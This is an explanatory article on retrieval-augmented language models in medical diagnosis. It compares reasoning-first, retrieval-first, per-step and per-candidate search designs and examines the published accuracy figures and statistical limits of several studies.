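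The prompt for diseases closely resembles the one for genes. The first step serves much the same purpose as the sorting stage in Sonoda and colleagues' two-step prompt. Step 3 instructs the model to "retrieve" the relevant genes, but with chain-of-thought prompting alone, the model has nothing to search and must recall them.

The corpus held about 64,000 documents. Three quarters came from OMIM, the catalogue of genetic disorders, and nearly all the rest from HPO, the vocabulary of abnormalities. The team capped passages at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average document had 289. The search returned three passages and a reranker kept one, so a model that had to list ten candidates received a page or less of outside evidence, quite possibly about a single disease. If that was the wrong disease, the model had no second passage to check it against.

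The patients' notes varied greatly in length and tidiness:

| Notes | Patients for the disease task | Patients for the gene task | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean notes, generated from structured patient records | 845 | 845 | 298 words |
| Case descriptions from published articles | none | 255 | 199 words |
| Hospital notes | 220 | 220 | 1,606 words |

### Most of the gain came with reasoning alone

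The next table compares the top-10 accuracy of DeepSeek ranking genes from clean notes with that of Llama naming diseases from hospital notes, which is the clearest contrast in the results. Brackets show the number of patients for whom the right answer was among the model's ten.

| Condition | DeepSeek, genes, clean notes (845 patients) | Llama, diseases, hospital notes (220 patients) |
|---|---|---|
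| Plain prompt | 11.72% (99) | 30.45% (67) |
| Reasoning alone | 41.18% (348) | 35.00% (77) |
| Retrieve-first | 42.13% (356) | 27.73% (61) |
| Reason-first | 41.54% (351) | 34.09% (75) |

On the clean notes, the model found the gene for 249 more patients with the five-step prompt than with the plain prompt. Searching before the reasoning (retrieve-first) added eight more patients, and searching after it added three. The five-step prompt alone therefore produced 97% of the 30-point gain of retrieve-first over the plain prompt, but readers of a report that compared only those two methods might well attribute the gain to the search.

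On the hospital notes, Llama correctly diagnosed ten more patients with the five-step reasoning prompt alone than with neither the prompt nor a retrieved passage. It diagnosed six fewer than with neither when it searched before reasoning, but only two fewer than with the prompt alone when it reasoned first.

Llama correctly diagnosed 77 patients with reasoning alone and 61 with retrieve-first. By the formula from the first section, at most 61 of the original 77 right answers can have survived the early search, so *a*, the share that survived, is at most 79%. It would be that high only if the passage corrected no wrong answers, since each correction would mean another right answer was lost. For reason-first, the same calculation gives a limit of 75 of the 77, or 97%. Some answers may have changed only because the model ran again.

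### Why a long note makes a poor query

The average hospital note was more than five times as long as the average clean note. Hospital notes commonly cover feeding, vaccinations, family arrangements, past infections and drug doses alongside the findings that point to a genetic disease. An embedding turns the whole note into one list of numbers, which gives it a single position among the passages.

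A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a share f of the note concerns the genetic disease and the rest concerns one unrelated matter, such as a chest infection. Picture the two subjects as arrows of length 1 at right angles, and let the note's embedding be their average, weighted by the share of each. The cosine between the note and a passage about the genetic disease is then

f / √(f² + (1 − f)²)

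The cosine between the note and a passage about the disease is 0.97 when 80% of the note is about the disease, but falls to 0.24 when only 20% is. In the second case, a passage about chest infections scores 0.97. Real notes cover many subjects, and embedding models do something more complicated than averaging, but a long note can still make the search favour passages about whatever takes up most of its text.

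Long notes can also be cut off, because many embedding models ignore everything after the first 512 tokens. In ordinary English, that is about 380 words, less than a quarter of the average hospital note. A clean note of 298 words would fit, but a search using the average note would depend only on what the doctor wrote first.

Wang et al. plotted the embeddings of their corpus in two dimensions, with similar texts close together. The documents formed an HPO cluster, an OMIM cluster and a cluster that mixed the two. Queries from the retrieve-first condition were spread across several clusters. A query that falls among disease descriptions may retrieve a candidate diagnosis, whereas one that falls among HPO entries may retrieve a description of a single abnormality that the doctor has already noted.

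The map is weaker evidence than it looks. Patients with different diseases should appear in different places, so a wide spread doesn't prove the search was bad. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two also distorts the distances. Precision and coverage, the measures from the first section, would show more directly whether the retrieved passages contained the information the model needed.

A written chain of reasoning is in principle a better query because the model has already left out the vaccinations and drug doses. In the five-step prompt, it has also restated the findings as HPO terms, which the corpus also uses. But the search is then biased towards the model's own guesses, as in the hiker's case.

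Developers can structure the query without asking for a diagnosis first. *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* describes such a design for inborn errors of immunity, which are inherited disorders of the immune system. A language model extracts infections, clinical features, laboratory tests, genetic data and other set categories of information from each patient's record. It does the same for the knowledge base, which contains an expert classification of these disorders and a textbook. The system then matches the patient to the sources by the extracted facts instead of by shared wording. This keeps the main advantage of the reason-first query while giving the model less opportunity to search for its own first guess.

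Other systems accept structured findings. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) presents DeepRare, which can take HPO terms and genetic test results as well as free text. On tasks that supplied HPO terms, it ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.18% of cases. However, someone has to produce those terms, and a system that receives them skips the step that went wrong with Llama and the hospital notes.

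### A girl with weak muscles

One patient in Wang et al.'s paper shows what retrieval can contribute when the note is clear. She has low muscle tone, no reflexes, weakness in the face and the muscles nearest the trunk, a high palate, delayed motor development and a stiff, bent ankle. The cause is a variant in *ACTA1*, the gene for a form of actin, one of the proteins that make muscle contract. Variants in this gene cause several muscle diseases present from birth.

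With the plain prompt, the model ranked *ACTA1* sixth. It ranked the gene first with conventional RAG, with retrieve-first and with reason-first.

A chain that followed the five steps might run as follows. Step 1 turns the note into HPO terms and places most of them under the musculoskeletal and nervous systems. Step 2 notes that the weakness began in childhood. Step 3 lists genes for inherited muscle diseases, including *ACTA1* and *NEB*, both of which can cause nemaline myopathy, a disease with this pattern of weakness. Step 4 favors *ACTA1* because the note mentions dominant inheritance, in which one altered copy of the gene is enough, while nemaline myopathy due to *NEB* usually requires two. Step 5 puts *ACTA1* at the top.

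A good passage on *ACTA1* could supply the same link between gene, symptoms and inheritance, which would explain why conventional RAG was enough. The paper gives no rank for reasoning alone in the girl's case, so we can't conclude from it that she needed both techniques. Her case would improve only top-1 accuracy, because sixth place already counts as correct in the top-10 results.

Her note would still be an awkward query because, besides seven abnormalities that she has, it names five that she lacks: intellectual disability, weakness in the hands and feet, paralysis of the eye muscles, drooling, and bulbar palsy (weakness of the muscles used for speaking and swallowing). Embedding searches often miss negation, so the results may include more diseases that cause those problems. The negated terms did no visible harm here. The first step of the reasoning prompt asks for the abnormalities that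 the patient has, which offers some protection, but only if the model leaves out the negated ones.

In the paper's other worked case, reasoning alone was enough. A boy was born with a single working ventricle, transposed great arteries, a blocked pulmonary valve and several small spleens. The model ranked the responsible gene, *ZIC3*, fourth with the plain prompt and first with the five-step prompt. *ZIC3* lies on the X chromosome, and variants in it disturb the left-right arrangement of organs, mostly in boys, so the second step, which concerns the patient's sex, may have helped.

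Both notes contain more than a doctor would know before the diagnosis. The girl's note reports that genetic testing found a variant affecting one copy of a gene, that the result fits a congenital muscle disorder, and that the condition is usually dominant. The boy's note reports a confirmed genetic condition. Neither note names the gene, but a doctor seeing the girl for the first time would have had to work out much of the information used in step 4.

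### Doubts about the comparison

Most of the pairwise differences between conditions were not statistically significant. With 845 patients, an accuracy of about 42% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the eight-patient difference between retrieve-first and reasoning alone could easily be due to chance. With 220 patients, the margin is about 6 points. The 7-point loss from searching first on the hospital notes is large enough to concern developers, but the test needs to be repeated on more patients. DeepSeek's increase from 12% to 41% is far too large to be due to chance.

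It is harder to tell whether reasoning caused that jump. The plain prompt tells the model to act as a genetic counsellor and forbids any explanation. The five-step prompt tells it to act as a geneticist specialising in links between genes and diseases, names the categories of finding to look for, and reminds it to consider age, sex and inheritance. The improvement could come from the role or the reminders as well as from the written steps. The jump is also oddly large for a model that already reasons without being asked, since step-by-step prompts usually added little to such models in the previous section. The plain prompt's strict format may have suppressed DeepSeek's normal reasoning, in which case part of the 29-point gain is due to a weakened baseline.

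The clean notes also favour the methods under test because they were written from lists of HPO terms. The five-step prompt asks the model to turn the prose back into HPO terms, and the corpus describes diseases in the same vocabulary. These conditions are about as easy as they can be for a search, yet reasoning with search succeeded for only a handful more patients than reasoning alone. The hospital notes are the more realistic test, because doctors wrote them without that vocabulary in mind.

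The two columns of results differ in several ways. One concerns genes and the other diseases, only one uses a reasoning model, and the notes differ in length as well as tidiness. Noise in the notes is a plausible reason why early retrieval did harm in only one column, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

The paper's discussion contradicts its results on which order does better, and gives a different value for one of the gene-ranking figures on hospital notes. The reported results are the better guide. Retrieve-first did slightly better on clean notes, and reason-first did more clearly better on hospital notes, but reasoning alone came within two points of the better order on both. A developer with clean, structured input could defend either order. For ordinary hospital notes, searching with the whole note is the riskier choice, and any trial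 should include a system with no search.

### A search for every step

A search can also follow each step of the reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, a separate project from the rare-disease comparison, call this method Retrieval Augmented Thoughts. It works as follows:

1. Draft. Input: the task. Output: a chain of n reasoning steps.
2. Write a query. Input: the task, the steps revised so far and the next step of the draft. Output: a search query.
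3. Search. Input: the query. Output: relevant passages.
4. Revise. Input: the task, the steps so far and the passages. Output: a corrected version of those steps.
5. Repeat. Add the next step of the draft and return to the query stage, until no steps remain.

The method has advantages over a single search at the end. Intermediate facts, such as which genes cause weakness of the face and trunk, are easier to find than the final answer to a hard question. Revising one step at a time is also safer, because a model that revises the whole chain at once may spoil steps that were already right. Each query uses corrected steps, so an early mistake need not mislead later searches.

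The team tested the method on programming, mathematics, creative writing and planning in the video game Minecraft, but not on medical cases. The table shows the share of problems solved or, for Minecraft, the share of plans that could be carried out.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Reasoning alone | Retrieval alone (five passages) | Search for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 65.9% | 63.8% | 61.8% | 71.4% |
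| Harder version of the same, GPT-3.5 | 51.3% | 44.7% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval), GPT-4 | 57.3% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| Minecraft planning, GPT-4 | 19.3% | 49.3% | 33.0% | 76.7% |

In all four rows, the combination clearly beat both reasoning alone and retrieval alone, unlike in the rare-disease results. The other programming tests included exceptions. On one, the small model CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 41.2% with the plain prompt to 39.1%.

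Some of the improvement may come from the repeated revision itself. For the mathematics problems, the system searched a library of programming notebooks, which was unlikely to contain missing facts about school arithmetic. The model also had several more chances to correct its work than under the other conditions. A fair medical trial would therefore include a version that revises each step without searching.

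Long patient notes would also cause trouble here, because each query draws on the original task, which for a diagnosis would include the note. If an embedding model processes all the text, the note can outweigh the reasoning step that the search is supposed to check. Having a language model condense the text into a short query would help, but it would require an extra run for every step.

The other obstacle is time, which Wang et al. raise in discussing long clinical notes. For a chain of five steps, the method needs one run of the model for the draft, five for the revisions, and five searches. If the model also writes the queries, the total is eleven runs, compared with two runs and one search for reason-first. The model would process an average hospital note at least six times, or more than 9,600 words, not counting passages or reasoning. Other developers keep the reasoning in one piece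 and have the model rewrite it as a short query, or run a separate search for each candidate diagnosis.

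## Where medical evidence is lost between the search and the answer

Wang et al. counted correct answers, which doesn't show whether the retrieved passages contained the needed facts. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (November 2025, since revised), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 doctors and medical trainees check the search, the citations and the answers by hand.

### Tracing each needed fact

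The team used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 responses.

The team reviewed published medical systems and copied their usual retrieval design. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on search logs from the research database PubMed, found the 16 passages closest to the question. The corpus held about 55 million passages, more than half of them from Wikipedia and the rest from PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a collection of review articles for clinicians.

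The experts worked with must-have statements, like the four needed facts in the hiker's example. The 200 questions had 1,924 of these, nearly ten each. For the patients' questions, the facts came from doctors' written answers. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the published explanations into single facts and picked out the essential ones. This means that one of the models under test helped write the answer key, although the team validated the list.

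| What the experts judged | Number of judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each of 16 passages supports each needed fact | 1,924 × 16 = 30,784 | 0.76 |
| Which of the 16 passages each cited reference came from | 1,627 × 16 = 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Whether each statement in the responses is true | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Whether each of four responses contains each needed fact | 1,924 × 4 = 7,696 | 0.74 |

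These add up to 80,482 judgements. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The experts agreed least about whether a statement was true.

### From the search to the response

Only 21.8% of the 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none was. Together the passages contained 40.7% of the needed facts. (The paper's first version put this figure at 33%.)

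The search covered only 27.8% of the needed facts for the exam cases, compared with 53.6% for the patients' questions, which are shorter and usually ask about one thing. In the first version, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of the exam cases. A system that keeps only one passage, as the rare-disease system did, may therefore often keep an irrelevant one.

The models then lost more of the evidence when they chose what to cite:

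| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts found in the 16 passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Needed facts found in the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |

References in the last row came from the models' memory. The team checked a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. If the sample was typical, more than a quarter of all of Llama's references were untraceable, even though it had 16 real passages to cite.

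Kim and colleagues also compared how often the responses contained each needed fact with and without retrieval, depending on what had happened to the evidence for it:

| Evidence for the needed fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
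| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. In the other two rows, the models left out facts that they had included without retrieval. Llama lost 7.3 points on facts that the search missed, which were 59% of all the needed facts. Without retrieval, GPT-4o's responses contained about 60% of the needed facts, more than the 16 passages did. A model that limits its answer to what the passages discuss will therefore tend to answer less completely.

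Factuality also fell with retrieval. The share of responses with no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Responses averaged about 20 statements, and the share of statements that were correct fell by 1.6 and 1.9 points, respectively. The size of GPT-4o's six-point fall is uncertain because it amounts to 12 responses out of 200, and factuality was the judgement the experts found hardest to agree on. But accuracy also fell on a larger set of 308 exam questions. GPT-4o got two fewer right (70.5%, down from 71.1%), and Llama got 11 fewer right (45.8%, down from 49.4%).

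Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were less often true. For Llama, 94.0% of statements citing a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.3% of those citing an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. The irrelevant passages may not have caused the errors, since the search probably also fails more often on hard questions.

The role of retrieval is clearer in some individual errors. GPT-4o at first judged a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, to be normal, but called it abnormal after reading a passage that gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved drug studies had used that dose. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned texts about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama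 described her. The corpus is mostly Wikipedia, which makes that error less surprising.

### Why similar text can lack the deciding fact

Text that resembles a case usually repeats its findings. To choose between two diseases, a doctor needs a finding that the diseases don't share, or a fact that isn't in the note, such as how soon a test turns positive. *RAR²* (2025), which describes a retrieval system for medical questions, gives the example of a note that lists a patient's age, sex and examination results when the doctor needs information about hypertension in pregnancy. Somebody has to interpret the results before the query can mention that condition.

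Similarity search can favour the wrong passage, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a note contains nine findings, eight of which fit two diseases equally well, and the embedding has one position for each finding or fact. Passage A lists the eight shared findings. Passage B gives the ninth finding, which separates the diseases, along with three facts that are not in the note. The cosine between the note and passage A is 8/(3 × √8), or 0.94. For passage B it is 1/(3 × 2), or 0.17. A search would rank passage A far above passage B, although passage A does not help distinguish the two diseases. Real embeddings also capture related meanings, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

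Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R2MED*, tested 15 search methods on 876 medical queries. A document counted as relevant if it supported the diagnosis or conclusion behind the query, even if it didn't share the query's wording. They scored each method with nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. The best method scored 31.4, about half its score on a standard collection of general searches (63.2).

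MedCPT, the model in the conventional system above, averaged 9.0 over all the queries, while an older method that matches words averaged 15.1. On exam questions that asked for a diagnosis, with textbooks as the corpus, MedCPT scored 2.0. It may have done poorly because it was trained on PubMed searches, which are mostly short and unlike a patient's history.

The best search method's score rose from 31.4 to 41.4 when the reasoning model o3-mini wrote out its inferences first. That comparison probably favours reasoning somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues found some of the relevant documents by searching with the correct answer and with a chain of reasoning written by o3, another OpenAI model. The collection is therefore rich in documents that such reasoning can find.

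A better embedding model may not be enough to make retrieval help. Kim and colleagues tested Llama on 500 MedQA questions, first without search and then with 16 passages from each of three search methods, tested separately. Llama got 67.2% right without search, compared with 66.0% with MedCPT, 65.4% with a newer general-purpose embedding model and 61.0% with word matching.

### A better query and a filter

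Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the two weak points, the search and the choice of passages. The result is a reason-first system with a filter:

1. Reason. Input: the question, with its answer options if it has any. Output: a step-by-step explanation, or rationale, ending in a provisional answer.
2. Search. Input: the rationale alone. Output: the passages closest to it.
3. Filter. Input: the question and one passage at a time. Output: "Yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence and "No" if it does not. The system discards every passage marked "No".
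4. Answer. Input: the question and the remaining passages. Output: the final answer.

The first repair, from an earlier system called RAG² by Sohn and others, is to search with a rationale instead of the original question. A rationale can shorten a long history or add medical terms that a short question lacks. The team left out the original question because including it often exceeded the embedding model's input limit. They retrieved 256 passages for each MedQA question, and the filter marked 32% as relevant when the query was a rationale and 13% when it was the question. Experts did not check these passages, so the figures include the filter's errors.

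The filter is a Llama-3.1-8B model that the team fine-tuned on the experts' judgements of 3,200 passages, 16 for each of the 200 questions. Before fine-tuning, 48.3% of the passages that Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 56.6% of the relevant ones. Fine-tuning raised these shares to 59.2% and 65.7%. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, was stricter: 69.7% of the passages it accepted were relevant, but it rejected two thirds of the relevant ones.

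An average search returned 16 passages, about 3.5 of them relevant. At its rates, the trained filter would keep roughly four passages, of which 2.3 would be relevant. The prompt would contain far fewer irrelevant passages, but the filter would also remove a third of the relevant ones, which is a reason to improve the search as well.

The paper's first version reports how much each repair contributed when Llama-3.1-8B received up to 32 passages. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on four sets of exam questions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

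| System | MedQA | MMLU (medical) | MMLU-Pro (medical) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2 (63.0–71.2) | 73.8 (70.0–77.6) | 62.0 (57.2–66.8) | 52.8 (48.4–57.2) |
| Conventional RAG | 63.6 (59.4–67.8) | 73.8 (69.8–77.6) | 64.2 (59.4–69.0) | 62.0 (57.8–66.2) |
| Filter only | 70.2 (66.0–74.2) | 76.0 (72.2–79.8) | 60.2 (55.1–65.2) | 63.4 (59.2–67.6) |
| Rationale query only | 73.0 (69.0–76.8) | 77.2 (73.4–80.8) | 61.8 (57.0–66.6) | 63.0 (58.6–67.4) |
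| Both repairs | 74.0 (70.2–77.8) | 80.0 (76.4–83.4) | 63.1 (58.3–67.9) | 64.8 (60.6–69.0) |

Averaged over the four sets, the filter added 1.6 points to conventional RAG, the rationale query added 2.9 and the two together added 4.6, so the repairs seem to fix different problems. On MMLU-Pro, however, all three repaired systems scored slightly below conventional RAG. On MedMCQA, conventional RAG had already supplied 9.2 points of the eventual 12-point gain. Most MedMCQA questions are short, so they contain less irrelevant detail that could mislead a search.

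The systems answered the same questions, so a test that compares them question by question can detect differences even where the intervals in the table overlap, as most neighbouring ones do. In that test, both repairs together beat no retrieval on all these sets except MMLU-Pro, and also on a harder set, MedXpertQA. The test used whichever number of passages, from 1 to 32, had worked best on each set, and choosing the number after seeing the results overstates the gain a little. On MedQA, the gain was 9.0 points with the best number and 6.8 with 32 passages.

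In these tests, the prompt also included the answer options when the model wrote its rationale, so its query could name a disease it would not have generated from a doctor's note.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

The revised paper extends the comparison to nine models and 2,374 exam questions. With both repairs, every model scored higher on average than with conventional RAG. The gains over using no retrieval, though, were generally smaller for better models, and the two best models gained nothing. Similarly, in the paper's first version, GPT-4o gained 6.6 points on MedXpertQA and 3.4 on MedMCQA, but nothing on the three question sets where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

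The next test used 1,278 Clinical Challenges, which are cases with multiple-choice questions published in the medical journal *JAMA*. With both repairs, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 percentage points, or about 64 cases. GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, scored 5.0 points lower with conventional RAG than it did unaided, and the repairs reduced that loss to 1.0 point.

The difference that chance could produce depends on how many answers changed between the two conditions. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than 1.7 points if one answer in ten changed, or 3.9 points if half did. GPT-5.4's loss with conventional RAG exceeds both limits, so it is too large to attribute to chance. The remaining difference of 1.0 point, about 13 cases, may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to add a search to GPT-5.4 for cases like these.

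The test closest to clinical practice used 2,019 past dermatology consultations at the Yale New Haven Health System, for which the models had to supply their own list of diagnoses. With both repairs, Llama-3.1-8B's top-1 accuracy rose by 10.5 points, or about 212 more patients with the right diagnosis in first place. The gain was twice as large as on the *JAMA* cases even without answer options to choose from, which answers part of the objection about those options. But the hospital allowed only models that could run within its approved computing systems, which excluded GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so this work doesn't show whether the strongest models gain or lose on real records.

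Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the models already know. A strong model can answer most exam questions from memory, so accurate passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still distract it. The researchers argue that retrieval is still useful for new guidelines, a hospital's local protocols and individual patients' records, which benchmarks rarely test and no model can have learned in training. They cite an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs.

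The reply is reasonable, but none of their test sets was built to check it. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) provides some support. It describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without an internet connection. The assistant searches 87 guideline documents, including national ones, and answers with a small Google model. On average, the retrieved passages did not improve that model's answers, and they made larger models' answers worse. However, answers were specific enough to act on when the documents contained the right passage, and became vague when they didn't. An average over many questions can therefore hide cases where the answer depends on a local protocol or a drug dose.

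Retrieval also doesn't help every weak model. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two versions of a Google model with 4 billion parameters, half the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The version trained on medical text was 6.8 points more accurate than the general version, but retrieval did not significantly improve either one. One suggested reason is that a model this small has trouble using three new passages while solving the problem. Another is the corpus, which consisted of explanations from an exam question bank.

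Two other comparisons of open models found similar results with standard searches. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found only modest gains for five models on biomedical questions. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) found that four models answered the public's questions about diabetes, digestive diseases and kidney diseases better without retrieval. Such questions are common, and their answers probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Llama's gains in the Yale work came from a system with both repairs, and its results with conventional RAG were as uneven as these.

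### A child with ehrlichiosis

A wrong first guess can misdirect a rationale query, as in the hiker's case. This happened in one of Kim and colleagues' cases, where a child had ehrlichiosis, one of the tick-borne infections on the hiker's list, but the model's first rationale favoured parvovirus, a common childhood virus. Both infections can cause fever, a rash and low blood counts, but ehrlichiosis needs prompt treatment with an antibiotic, which doesn't treat viral infections.

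The rationale was the entire query, so it directed the search towards parvovirus. Judging by the results for exam cases, a search using the child's original description might have found little of use, but it would not have focused on one wrong disease.

The filter offers little protection here. It checks whether a passage contains evidence that bears on the question, so an accurate account of fever and rash in parvovirus infection can easily pass. It cannot add a passage on ehrlichiosis that the search never returned. All 3,200 of its training passages came from searches with the original question, so it was not trained on what a search returns when the model's first guess is wrong.

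Dermatologists also reviewed the diagnosis lists for 40 of the Yale patients without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated the top three diagnoses as appropriate somewhat more often when the system used both repairs, though 40 cases are too few to be conclusive. Every approach, with or without retrieval, missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases (15%), and with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Better retrieval moved the correct disease to the top of the list for many patients in the full set of records, but it did not reduce the number of missed severe or urgent diagnoses in this sample.

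## Searching separately for each candidate diagnosis

A search based on a model's first guess can miss the right disease, as happened with the child who had ehrlichiosis. Searching more than once can reduce this risk. A system can base follow-up queries on earlier results or run a separate search for each disease under consideration.

### Follow-up questions

In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed the first approach for medical questions and called it i-MedRAG. The model reads the question and writes one or more queries. For each query, a conventional RAG system finds passages and the model writes a short answer from them. The system keeps the queries and answers but not the passages, which would take up too much of the prompt. In the next round the model reads this history and writes new queries.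 After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question.

One of their examples is a man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first course of chemotherapy. The question is how the drug that caused these symptoms works against the cancer, but the drug is not named. GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly when it reasoned without sources. After a single search, it replied that it could not answer without knowing the drug. With i-MedRAG, its first two queries, on how drugs for this cancer work and on their side effects, returned nothing useful. Its third query, on which of these drugs can damage hearing, turned up cisplatin. The fourth, on how cisplatin works, returned the answer, which is that it cross-links DNA. The first query could not have included the word "cisplatin", because the model got the name from the results of the third.

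The table shows accuracy on MedQA and on the medical part of MMLU, where most questions are simpler.

| Model and test | Reasoning alone | One search | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.7% | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU (medical) | 72.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (medical) | 77.2% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

Llama's MedQA score is 75.0% in the paper's text. On MedQA, follow-up queries raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over a single search, and more rounds generally helped. On MMLU they added less than half a point, and accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds. Llama gained about 9 points over reasoning alone, and Kim and colleagues achieved a similar gain on MedQA with a rationale query and a filter.

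More queries require more model runs and searches. With m rounds of n queries each, the model runs m times to write queries, m × n times to answer them and once more at the end. The cisplatin question, with four rounds of one query, took nine runs and four searches.

In another example, a woman had a fever and a tender lower left abdomen. In its first round, Llama generated separate queries about the symptoms of *Clostridium difficile* infection and the usual findings in diverticulitis. Her case matched the description of diverticulitis, so the model correctly chose a CT scan as the next test. Llama searched for both candidates here, but i-MedRAG does not require it to.

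### A fixed search for every option

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes Radiology Retrieval and Reasoning (RaR), which does require a separate search for each candidate diagnosis. RaR is built around Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference work for radiologists, and answers multiple-choice questions from text alone.

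One of their questions concerns a patient with symptoms throughout the body and a mass in the left atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The mass looks dark on the scan and involves the septum, the wall between the atria. The options are cardiac myxoma and papillary fibroelastoma (both benign tumours), rhabdomyosarcoma (a cancer) and a blood clot. RaR takes seven steps:

1. **Extract.** Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, condenses the question into key phrases, such as the dark mass and its position on the septum.
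2. **Plan.** A supervisor module, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, plans a report with one section for each of the four options and assigns each section to a separate research module.
3. **Search.** Each research module searches Radiopaedia for the name of its option alone, for example "papillary fibroelastoma", and then for the name combined with the patient's findings.
4. **Refine.** If the results are inadequate, the module simplifies the query or tries synonyms. After four attempts without enough evidence, it records the gap.
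5. **Write.** The module sets out the evidence for and against its option, with links to the articles.
6. **Compile.** The supervisor joins the four sections and adds an introduction and a conclusion that compares the options without choosing one.
7. **Answer.** The model under test receives the question, the options and the report, and makes the choice.

A question with four options can therefore take as many as 16 searches. Myxoma is the classic tumour at this site, so one search with the whole description could easily return little else. RaR also searches for evidence on the clot and the two other tumours, which gives the answering model evidence to compare.

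### Results for 25 models

Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on 104 questions. They based 80 of the questions on published cases from the Radiological Society of North America, and radiologists had written the other 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 drafted the wrong answer options, which a radiologist then checked.

Each model answered the questions unaided, with single-step retrieval and with RaR. In the single-step system, GPT-3.5 chose up to five keywords to find Radiopaedia articles, and the model being tested received the three passages closest to the question. Mean accuracy was 67% unaided (about 70 correct answers), 69% with single-step retrieval (about 72) and 75% with RaR (about 78).

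The next table shows six of the models. The last two columns compare RaR with the unaided answers. The number of right answers lost can be calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Unaided | Single-step | RaR | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 37% | 46% | 42% | 22 of 66 | 17 of 38 |
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 51% | 66% | 27 of 55 | 7 of 49 |
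| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% | 13 of 29 | 4 of 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% | 6 of 19 | 8 of 85 |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 7 of 19 | 0 of 85 |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% | 3 of 15 | 1 of 89 |

DeepSeek-R1 kept 91% of its right answers, a larger share than Ministral-8B's 86%, but still lost accuracy, as the first section's formula allows. GPT-5 started from the same score as DeepSeek-R1 and kept every right answer, so strong models can evidently differ a good deal in how well they withstand a misleading report. GPT-5 gained accuracy, whereas its successor GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with conventional RAG on the *JAMA* cases, though the questions and the search both differed.

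The seven smallest models gained an average of 11.4 points, and seven mid-sized models gained 7.6. The six largest gained 3.0, which could be due to chance. Four models with extra medical training gained 8.8, so the reports still helped despite that training.

The evidence is weaker for individual models. After the team corrected for testing so many models, only Ministral-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B scored significantly higher than they had unaided, and none scored significantly higher than it had with single-step retrieval. The difference between the averages is highly significant, but that test treats the 25 models as the sample. All of them read the same 104 reports, so one very helpful report could raise most of their scores at once. The test shows that the gain was common among models, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on new questions.

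A second set of questions, which were not available online, gives better evidence on that. Radiologists at the Technical University of Munich supplied 65 board-style questions with five options each. Mean accuracy rose from 81% unaided to 88% with RaR. The smallest models gained 14.7 points, while the largest changed by −0.2 points. Gains for the mid-sized and medically trained models were not significant on this set.

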